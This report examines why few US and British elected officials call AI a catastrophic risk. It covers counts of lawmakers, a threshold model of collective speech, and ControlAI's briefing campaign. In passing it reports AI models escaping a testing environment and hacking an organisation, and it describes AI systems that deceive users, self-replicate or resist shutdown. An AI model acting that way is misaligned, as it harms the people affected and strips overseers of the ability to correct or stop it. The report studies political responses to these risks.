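# Why few elected officials describe AI as a catastrophic risk

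## What catastrophic framing is and how many officials use it

Catastrophic framing means publicly describing artificial intelligence (AI) as something that could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, and treating that as a reason to act. Many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies talk this way. Most American voters tell pollsters that AI worries them. Elected officials were late to adopt this framing. In the US Congress, only a handful of members used it in 2024, and although their number rose steeply in autumn 2026, they were still a minority in both chambers that November.

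People who study or lobby Congress have suggested several barriers that may keep officials from using catastrophic framing. Officials may fear ridicule or disbelieve the warnings, and their staffs may lack the expertise to judge those warnings. Voters rarely choose a candidate on the issue, the AI industry spends heavily on campaigns, and opponents can accuse a worried politician of helping China. Weighing these explanations requires care in deciding which statements count as catastrophic framing, because members of Congress talk about AI often but mostly discuss other aspects of it.

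### Which statements count

A speaker uses catastrophic framing when they both name a harm on the scale of mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control and conclude that somebody should do something about it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, meets both halves of the definition about as plainly as anyone in Congress. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office's summary of his bill, focuses on the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on AI as a tool in human hands. It cites what happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. The bill would fund research at NIST, the federal standards agency, on detecting and preventing ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman drafted the bill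 in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a stronger remedy. Sanders's office announced legislation to pause the development of more powerful AI and ban systems that humanity cannot fully control. Casar said that superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could lead to American deaths.

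An official can describe AI as a catastrophic risk without thinking catastrophe is likely or claiming expertise. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity is too large to ignore (Zephaniah Roe, *What Washington Says About AGI*, January 2026). Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said "we might want to listen" when people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat.

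Most concern about AI in Congress is about harms smaller than catastrophe. In June 2026 a group of House members wrote to safety executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking chatbots to shootings and suicides. The letter, published by Rep. Foushee's office (2026), is about individual deaths. An account of a 2026 roundtable on Rep. Min's office website gives a fair sample of the other concerns. One member worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI pornography of real people, and a third about energy use and the climate. Rep. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces take lethal action. His concern was about control over a particular military decision, not a permanent loss of human control.

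People can mistake a catastrophic warning for an ordinary one even when it is read aloud. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, an old sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. By January 2026, Roe was listing Blumenthal among the members most concerned about the risk to humanity.

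Warnings about misuse are harder to classify, because someone could use AI to kill a great many people. The definition depends on the size of the harm the speaker names, regardless of who or what causes it. A warning that criminals will use AI to break into banks falls outside it. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has said that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics. That would mean mass death, so his warning counts if he treats it as a reason to act. A 2024 proposal by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and two other senators is a borderline case because it doesn't specify how widespread the harm would be. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Reed's office, refers to "catastrophic challenges" and to stopping foreign adversaries and bad actors from causing "widespread harm" with frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

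Rep. Casar is another borderline case. A letter requesting hearings, which his office published, cites three incidents in which Anthropic's models left their testing environment and hacked another organisation. The writers urge Congress to act before such an incident leads to a "much larger catastrophe", and give hospitals and banks as examples of what is at stake. Casar's remarks on superintelligence qualify as catastrophic framing, but that passage alone would not.

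An official can expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive soon without using catastrophic framing. The official may fear only that another country will get it first, not that people will lose control of it. Sen. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has said that the finish line of the AI race may be AGI, or "human-level or greater machine cognition". In Roe's reading of his statements, Ricketts worries only about losing that race to China. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, is also alarmed without using catastrophic framing. She has said that if the United States falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

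Rep. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, comes closer. He has said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but he added that the cat is out of the bag and that the question now is who wins. He expresses a vague fear for humankind, then treats it as a reason to move faster. The same fear would have counted as catastrophic framing if he had called for safeguards.

Members also support AI regulation for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as privacy or states' rights. In 2025 House Republicans tried to block most state AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page that accompanies Soares's book, includes the remark among its examples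 of officials taking notice. But Greene's argument was about states' rights, and in the rest of the sentence she complained about destroying federalism. Members can also be concerned about safety without using catastrophic language. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whom Roe counts as concerned about safety, wrote in September 2026 that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent, deliberate policymaking.

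### From the extinction statement to the first bills

Politicians took this language from the people building the technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Campaigners still rely on the statement, and *AI Safety Briefing*, a leaflet for lobbying Congress, reprints it near the top.

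Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the statement. Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated its comparison with nuclear war and said the world must take the warning seriously. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech that October.

Congress was still learning about AI when the statement came out. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that he and his staff had met more than 100 chief executives, scientists and other experts, according to Ponca City News' *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk*. In December 2023, within seven months of the statement, Schumer and three colleagues held a forum for senators titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, objected to this framing on behalf of a technology policy think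 tank and traced most doomsday scenarios to the notion of "God-like AI", a phrase from an investor's newspaper article.

Little came of it at first. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that a bipartisan Senate report that year largely sidestepped the threat to humans, and that in June "a handful of lawmakers", including Romney, told reporters they planned to press the issue. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

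### The count of January 2026

Roe made the first attempt to cover every member. He had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each member's public statements on AI. From the results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how seriously each member takes AGI, how concerned they are about existential risk, and how far competition with China drives their views. For the existential risk score, Roe told the model to look for people who think AI endangers humanity, "not just the US". He then plotted the scores against ratings of each member's ideology from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The project cost about $300.

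Roe found roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress.

Roe's list names 21 people. He describes eleven of them, about 2 percent of Congress, as concerned about safety, though he adds a reservation for three. He notes, for example, that Rep. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii had said very little in public. He calls three more "somewhat" or "maybe" concerned. The remaining seven, including Ricketts and Mace, talk mainly or only about beating China.

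Of the 21 members on the same list, ten are Republicans, ten are Democrats and one is Sanders, so expecting AGI was not partisan in January 2026. Roe's plots show the same thing across the members he could score. Of the eleven who fear for humanity, eight are Democrats and only two, Hawley and Moran, are Republicans. These numbers are small, and they support a lean toward Democrats but not much more. Six of the seven who talk about China are Republicans. Roe found that most members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, but he said the plot as a whole looked mostly like noise. He thought he saw a faint U shape, with moderates less worried than members at either end. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* pointed out that this shape could appear by chance because few members are moderates, and Roe agreed that this was possible.

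Roe checked the quotes he published, reviewed a sample of the scores, and found at least one minor error in the model's research. To make the scores less random, he averaged all the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability, instead of taking a single answer. The scale is still vague, however, and some of the published quotes fit their labels poorly. Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was listed as taking AGI seriously because of a sentence calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which almost anyone in Congress might have said. Hawley's quote is about "the transhumanist revolution", and his bill with Blumenthal is much better evidence that he takes AGI seriously. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, was listed because of a podcast he recorded in 2023.

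The 151 blanks are also ambiguous. Some of those members had presumably said nothing, but others may have made comments on social media that a web search missed. Roe later remarked that posts on X contain a lot of useful extra context.

### Later counts and the letter of May 2026

Two later surveys of Congress cover views on AI in general rather than catastrophic framing. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (June 2026), Anusha Mathur classified 256 members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical, but a member could be classified as critical for defending privacy or state laws. Newsweek's scorecard of September 2026 covers all 537 members it counts and grades them on regulation, jobs, the economy, safety and national security. According to *Media Monitor*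 (2026), Republicans average 3.64, a lean toward building data centers, and Democrats average 1.97. Both surveys show a clear party split over AI policy, much sharper than anything Roe found about extinction. Using them to measure catastrophic framing would greatly overstate how common it is among Democrats.

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 19 November 2026) grades members of Congress on their public statements. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 representatives in the Congress that convenes in January 2027 have said something that takes catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded the statements first, then Amram checked the grades of nearly every senator and, less thoroughly, those of House members.

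The count rose from eleven members to 162 in ten months, partly because more members spoke out. After a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, dozens of members called for urgent action. The counting methods also differed. Roe published a short list of the members who stood out, while Amram counted everyone with one of his two top grades. The lower of those grades includes Schumer, whom Amram plainly regards as lukewarm compared with Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today." Amram also searched X, where much of the September reaction took place. Nobody has used the same method for both dates, so the true size of the increase is unknown. Still, it seems safe to say that "few officials" was accurate in January 2026 but no longer described the Senate by November.

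Between those dates, 35 House members signed a letter that came close to catastrophic framing without using it. Rep. Latta's office (2026) published it on 13 May. The 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats wrote to the national cyber director about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to the company, had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They asked for a plan to handle the large number of discoveries, wider access to such models for network defenders, and a way to detect sudden jumps in what frontier AI can do, including in AI research and in helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

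Many researchers expect loss of control to begin with that last item, as AI systems build their own successors. The signers gave other reasons for watching it, writing that successor models would make theft of the technology more dangerous and shorten the time that government and industry have to respond. Extinction and loss of control do not appear in the letter. Yet Lieu, Beyer, Moran and two more of Roe's eleven signed it, so at least five signers were willing to talk about the larger danger elsewhere. The drafters may have left that danger out to win Republican signatures, or they may have kept to cybersecurity simply because they were writing to a cyber official.

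Six months later the wording had changed. On 19 November Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat who had also signed the May letter, launched a House caucus on AI safety. Their press release lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the dangers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, whereas more than half of the signers in May were. Joining a caucus is a bigger commitment than signing a letter, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the broader warning still reduced Republican support somewhat.

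### Belief, statement and vote

All these counts measure what officials say in public. What they believe is a separate question, and how they vote is another.

Members do control how much of what they believe they say publicly. When Mathur emailed offices to check her labels, anxious communications staff from Democratic offices called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that category. Rep. Dave Min of California had earlier said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but his office now sent a statement that began with exciting innovation. Members can also keep disbelief private. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior House Democrat would say only anonymously that the departing Anthropic researcher was wrong. A member who says nothing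 may therefore be worried or unworried, and a count of statements does not distinguish the two.

A commenter on Roe's post who works in politics recommended comparing members' votes with their words, because a politician can voice concern about a problem and then oppose every bill that addresses it by pointing to some flaw in each. But Congress has held hardly any votes that would reveal a view on catastrophe. Nearly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, they were still pressing congressional leaders to put it to a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that late that September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections was one on electricity costs. The most lopsided vote on the subject, the Senate's 99 to 1 rejection in July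 2025 of the ban on state AI laws, does not show how many of the 99 feared for humanity, because it brought together senators who cared about children, consumers, federalism and much else.

This report therefore seeks to explain officials' public statements, using their beliefs and votes as supporting evidence where that evidence exists. A good explanation has to account for who speaks, who stays silent, and when that changes. Pressures that affect every member equally cannot be the whole explanation, because Sherman and Hawley spoke early while most of their colleagues said nothing. So many more members were speaking in November 2026 than in January that conditions which stayed the same all year cannot by themselves explain the change. An explanation based only on ignorance of where the technology is heading is hard to reconcile with Ricketts, who expects machines that match or exceed human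 thinking and worries about which country will own them.

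## Fear of sounding like science fiction

One explanation for officials' silence is that warnings about AI sound like the plot of a film, so a politician who repeats them can expect people to laugh. This explanation assumes that some officials privately take the risk seriously, that they expect colleagues, journalists or voters to mock them if they say so, and that this expectation is the reason they stay quiet.

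The argument holds only if all three are true. If hardly anyone in Congress privately worries, ridicule isn't what keeps members quiet. If members do worry but stay quiet because of donors or China, making the subject respectable would change little.

### Private worry and public laughter

Private worry is hard to document, but *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account published by the office of Rep. Dave Min, offers the best glimpse of it. It describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied "I don't think it's going to kill us", then said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Rep. Maxwell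 Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and compared the situation in ten years to a house on fire.

Members do raise the subject in a low-key setting, and Crane got a direct answer. But the roundtable was not closed, and Min's office published the account on its website. Crane also raised extinction as a question, which lets a member mention it without asserting anything. Frost's image of a burning house could refer to lost jobs as easily as to losing control of AI. The roundtable is decent evidence that one or two members were uneasy, but weak evidence that a large group is hiding its fears.

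Mockery is easier to find, at least in 2023. At a White House press briefing that spring, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about a researcher's prediction that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, chuckled, and The Independent reported that several other people in the room did too. Her answer began "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. They may have been laughing at Doocy's delivery and not at the idea, but a politician watching would still have had reason to fear being laughed at for raising it.

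The best evidence of a penalty inside Congress comes from the reaction to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic with a warning in September 2026. The senior Democrat who anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong added that anyone bringing "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". This lawmaker is the top Democrat on a committee, so the opinion matters to anyone who wants that committee's attention. The remark doesn't quite show ridicule, though, because the lawmaker thought the prediction was false, and people generally lose credibility with listeners who think their claims are false.

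The dozens of members who called for urgent action that week used their own names, while a skeptical lawmaker would speak only anonymously. If members had still mainly feared being mocked for worrying about AI, one would expect the reverse. The lawmaker may have had other reasons to stay anonymous, but the remark is consistent with a shift in which position Congress found embarrassing.

Voters seem less likely than journalists or colleagues to laugh at warnings of an AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey study from Harvard, compares how several groups responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70 percent agreed. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 percent did. The polls differ in date and context, so the gap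 may not mean much. If it is real, a politician surrounded by recent graduates of such universities could easily overestimate how strange the idea sounds to everyone else.

Many officials have also brought up science fiction. In an article from his office, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders introduced the danger with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One official quoted in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* insisted that AGI "is very far from science fiction". At the April roundtable, Burlison praised one company's automated factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. A 2025 House hearing included a clip from *The Matrix*.

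People who deny that they are talking about science fiction presumably expect someone to say they are, which supports the premise about expected mockery. But that expectation did not stop these people from speaking, and we have no quotations from those it did stop.

### How one missing person keeps a group quiet

The risk of ridicule also depends on how many others have already spoken. A lone senator who talks about extinction may seem eccentric, but reporters have to take a group of forty seriously. Small differences between members can therefore determine whether nearly all of them speak or almost none do.

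The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point at which the person begins to see the benefits of acting as greater than the costs. His main example is a riot, where a bigger crowd makes each rioter less likely to be arrested, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

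Ten legislators might all privately worry about AI but differ in how many colleagues must speak about it before they will. The boldest needs none, so her threshold is 0. The next needs one, the next two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. Once the boldest gives a speech, the legislator with threshold 1 speaks, then the one with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all ten have spoken.

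If a slightly more cautious legislator, with a threshold of 2, replaces the one whose threshold is 1, the boldest still speaks. But the other nine are all waiting for at least two speakers, so they stay silent even though they are worried. If the missing threshold is higher, more legislators speak before the chain stops.

| Thresholds of the ten legislators | Average threshold | Number who end up speaking |
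|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The bottom row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). All ten legislators are keen to act, but each needs one other to go first, so nobody starts.

Granovetter put the process into an equation. F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have spoken by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the chain stops where F(r) = r. In the second group, the first speaker makes up 10 percent of the legislators and is the only one with a threshold of 10 percent or lower, so F(0.1) = 0.1 and the chain stops at once.

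Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." Silence in Congress is therefore no better evidence of secret alarm than of indifference.

The model also doesn't isolate the fear of ridicule. A threshold reflects every benefit and drawback a person perceives, so a member who waits for nine colleagues to speak first may fear ridicule, a donor or the party leadership. If many members suddenly spoke up, that would suggest they had been watching one another, but it wouldn't show what they had feared. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test.

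In Granovetter's model, people never act until their threshold is met. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the group approaches the threshold, and in their simulations a little randomness made chains much less likely to break when one person was missing. Under the less random of their two main settings, each of the two members with threshold 2 in the second group of legislators has about a 12 percent chance of speaking in any round after the boldest has spoken. At least one of them will probably speak within three rounds if the boldest keeps talking. Real legislators are surely this erratic, so a long silence is harder to blame on one missing person and suggests that many members have high thresholds or no wish to speak at all.

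One would expect officials with little to lose to be the first to warn about catastrophic AI risk. Mitt Romney, one of the lawmakers Roll Call found pressing the issue in June 2024, was in his last year in the Senate. But Lieu, Sherman and Hawley also raised it and were not retiring, so having little to lose explains at best part of why some officials speak out.

### What a joint statement changes

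The missing person matters because legislators speak one after another. If all ten instead sign the same statement before it is released, each has nine co-signers, which is enough for even the most cautious.

The legislators still have to believe that the others will sign. In the version of the model in Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, a person joins only if the total number taking part reaches her threshold, so she has to work out what other people know and will do. Suppose a pollster questions the ten legislators in confidence, then privately tells each one that all ten are worried. Each now knows that the others are worried but not whether they were told the result, so none can count on the others to sign. If the pollster instead reads the result aloud with all ten in the room, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know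 it, and so on.

A public list of names has the same effect, and it is harder to back out of than a poll answer. Later speakers can also cite it. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) includes the line "I am not alone in believing this matters" and cites more than 100 parliamentarians who had backed the same statement.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

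The statement came from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its campaign in the British parliament is the closest thing to a test of whether fear of ridicule keeps politicians quiet, because its staff asked them one at a time to sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

Most information about ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers comes from the people who ran it. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of 140 first briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

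Its staff asked each person to support a short statement. According to the first sentence, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the rest, supporters praise specialised AI for science and medicine, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

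When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and staffers, they told García Martínez, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." This is the most direct evidence for the ridicule argument from either country, but the MPs and staffers were guessing what their colleagues would dare to do. More than 100 of those colleagues later signed the statement.

Lawmakers faced obstacles besides fear of embarrassment. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Others had not heard the case before, and were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. Many signers, then, probably had no private worry to hide until shortly before they signed.

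García Martínez describes growth that resembles a threshold model. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because taking a stance seemed riskier to them. Numbers then rose steadily with each briefing. The campaign became easier after 40 or 50 supporters, as signers introduced colleagues and MPs "saw trusted colleagues getting involved".

The published totals only partly support García Martínez's claim that the message is spreading "faster and faster". The list passed 100 names by early December 2025, when TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) covered it. That was about a year after systematic briefings began, so the list had grown by roughly eight names a month. It reached 125 by 5 May 2026, a rate of about five a month since December, and Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) still gave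 the figure as more than 125 on 30 July. Recruitment therefore seems to have slowed. However, the evidence for "faster and faster" is a run of parliamentary debates and questions, and ControlAI was by then turning its attention to a ban.

The share of people who signed after a meeting fits the model better. ControlAI put it at about one in three in May 2025, and the figure for the whole campaign up to May 2026 was about 48.5 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, a larger share must have signed after later meetings than after early ones. A longer list of signatories would explain the increase, but so would a more practised pitch or a year of alarming AI news.

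### How much the briefings caused

The 48.5 percent figure comes from an assessment of ControlAI that lgonza and a co-author posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The assessment is only loosely independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They declared the conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and took most of their figures from ControlAI. They concluded that donors should give ControlAI more money.

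They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months, about twice that rate. It had about three people working on Parliament, and most MPs had never thought about the subject.

However, the ranking depends on who is counted. Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 47 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. lgonza points out that it had large advantages, including Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a public that already favoured a referendum.

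The 48.5 percent figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. There was also no comparable group of parliamentarians who weren't briefed, so it is unclear what would have happened without the briefings. García Martínez concedes that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also helped.

The briefings still very likely produced most of the signatures, because somebody has to show politicians a particular paragraph before they will sign it. The campaign also encouraged members of the public to email their MPs, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to more than 10,000 such emails. It is much less certain whether the briefings changed what British politicians do about AI. To judge that, one has to look at actions that require more commitment than signing a statement.

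### From signatures to a bill

Signing carried fairly little political risk. The sentence about extinction reports what experts have said, so signers can endorse it without making a prediction themselves. The closing request repeats a promise the government had already made. Half of the Westminster signers sit in the Lords and never stand for election, and the 32 signers from devolved legislatures do not set national security policy. About 7 percent of the House of Commons had signed by May 2026.

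On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Only eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Even Sobel argued for it in The Telegraph partly by talking about co-ordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Few of his colleagues will dismiss that threat as science fiction.

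On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligent AI in Britain, restrict the work that leads up to it, and punish offenders with large fines or prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would forbid any system that could seriously damage national security through its ability to displace or subvert human authorities.

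Sobel's speech to the Commons shows no sign that he feared sounding like science fiction. He said superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to copy itself and resist shutdown, and compared it to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centers. He then said Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban is a far stronger demand than binding regulation, so the letter is stronger evidence that British politicians had lost their fear of the subject than the original statement was. But Coxon's warning had appeared on the day Sobel introduced the bill, so we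 can't tell how much of the letter's support came from two years of briefings and how much from that week's news. Supporters also risked little, because the government opposed the bill and backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to build itself without human control, at a hearing of the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four parts: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He named losing control of AI as the danger and as his reason for acting, so the speech at least comes very close to describing AI as a catastrophic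 risk.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister is careful about how he sounds. He says he took "considerable advice" before speaking, reads aloud from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and denies wanting "to create a sense that all is doom". He then turns to health research and productivity.

Burnham credited the speech to conversations with the institute, the AI companies and other leaders. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza counted that briefing in early May 2026, apparently before Burnham arrived there. The evidence that ControlAI's campaign caused the speech is weak, though the campaign may have made such a speech easier to give by getting many parliamentarians to say something stronger first.

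### Britain without super PACs

British politicians face no super PACs, the American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. García Martínez cites reports of up to $200 million for two pro-industry super PACs in the 2026 midterms. An MP who signs ControlAI's statement risks some teasing, but a member of Congress who says the same thing may also face an expensive advertising campaign. The British result therefore doesn't show that the same briefings would work as well in Washington.

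Britain had no super PACs in autumn 2024, yet ControlAI still struggled to find its first ten supporters there. Something other than campaign money was keeping British politicians quiet, perhaps fear of ridicule, unfamiliarity with the subject, or not having been asked. The AI industry did have influence in Britain, but mostly with ministers. In official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI.

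Britain was not obviously ahead by the end of 2026, either. In November, Amram counted about 30 percent of the next Congress as taking catastrophic risk seriously, though the count includes anyone who has made a serious public remark, which is a lower bar than signing a prepared statement. Most of the American increase must have had causes other than ControlAI, whose American operation was small. By May 2026, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices.

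### What makes the subject safer to raise

Nobody seems to have tested how credible voters find the same politician with and without extinction language. The Harvard study is about the closest, but it measured people's views of the risk before and after a public event, not their opinion of a politician. A good experiment would also ask legislators to guess how voters would answer. If legislators expected voters to be much harsher than they were, the fear of ridicule would be partly mistaken, and publishing the result might reduce it.

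The people who did speak drew on the authority of others. ControlAI's statement opens with Nobel laureates, and Burnham read from his own institute's letter, so any ridicule would fall on the scientists rather than the politician. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article on PoliticsHome, answers the comparison with science fiction by conceding that audiences have long taken comfort in such stories being fiction, then arguing that they no longer can.

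If the threshold model is even roughly right, members will also be more willing to speak when others join them. The organisers of a letter could promise to publish it only once, say, twenty members have signed, so that nobody has to be first. Recruiting a mildly cautious colleague, whose support could bring in more cautious ones, would also help more than getting another speech from someone who already gives them.

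Security language also helps. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that superintelligence could be an existential threat to humanity, and in the same interview complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development. Colleagues can easily accept that combination, but they can just as easily act only on the concern about falling behind.

The largest change came from outside any legislature. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, and other company staff backed it up. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an "esoteric debate" then became a "gut-level question for lawmakers". A member who raised extinction that week was discussing the news. However, Coxon's version gave a date, the end of the decade, and the committee leader's complaint was about extreme predictions. Politicians who repeat the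 date risk being proved wrong in 2030, a risk they avoid by using Beyer's argument that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is too large.

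## Disbelief in the risk and distrust of those who warn of it

Many officials may be silent because they think the warnings are wrong, not because they are hiding a private worry. Some skeptics regard an AI catastrophe as speculative. Some suspect that the companies giving the warnings stand to gain from them. Some think that talk of catastrophe, true or not, draws attention away from harms AI already causes. An official can hold all these views at once, but different evidence would change each of them.

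### The danger as speculation

Omaar gave senators an early version of this argument at their forum in December 2023 by comparing fear of AI with fear of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers on whether such a machine could produce black holes, and press coverage turned their question into a fear that it would destroy the Earth. No dangerous black hole appeared, and Omaar concluded that halting the research would have been a mistake. People often claim that a new technology has given humanity a power it cannot control, so another such claim is weak evidence.

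The track record is a fair point, although it could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the laboratory that runs the collider denied it was dangerous, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement saying their technology might be.

Omaar still told senators that they have to contend with the possible risks, because some experts warn of them, others dismiss the warnings, and "policymakers are unable to know which group is right about the future". Omaar suggested an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would watch for AGI and prepare a response.

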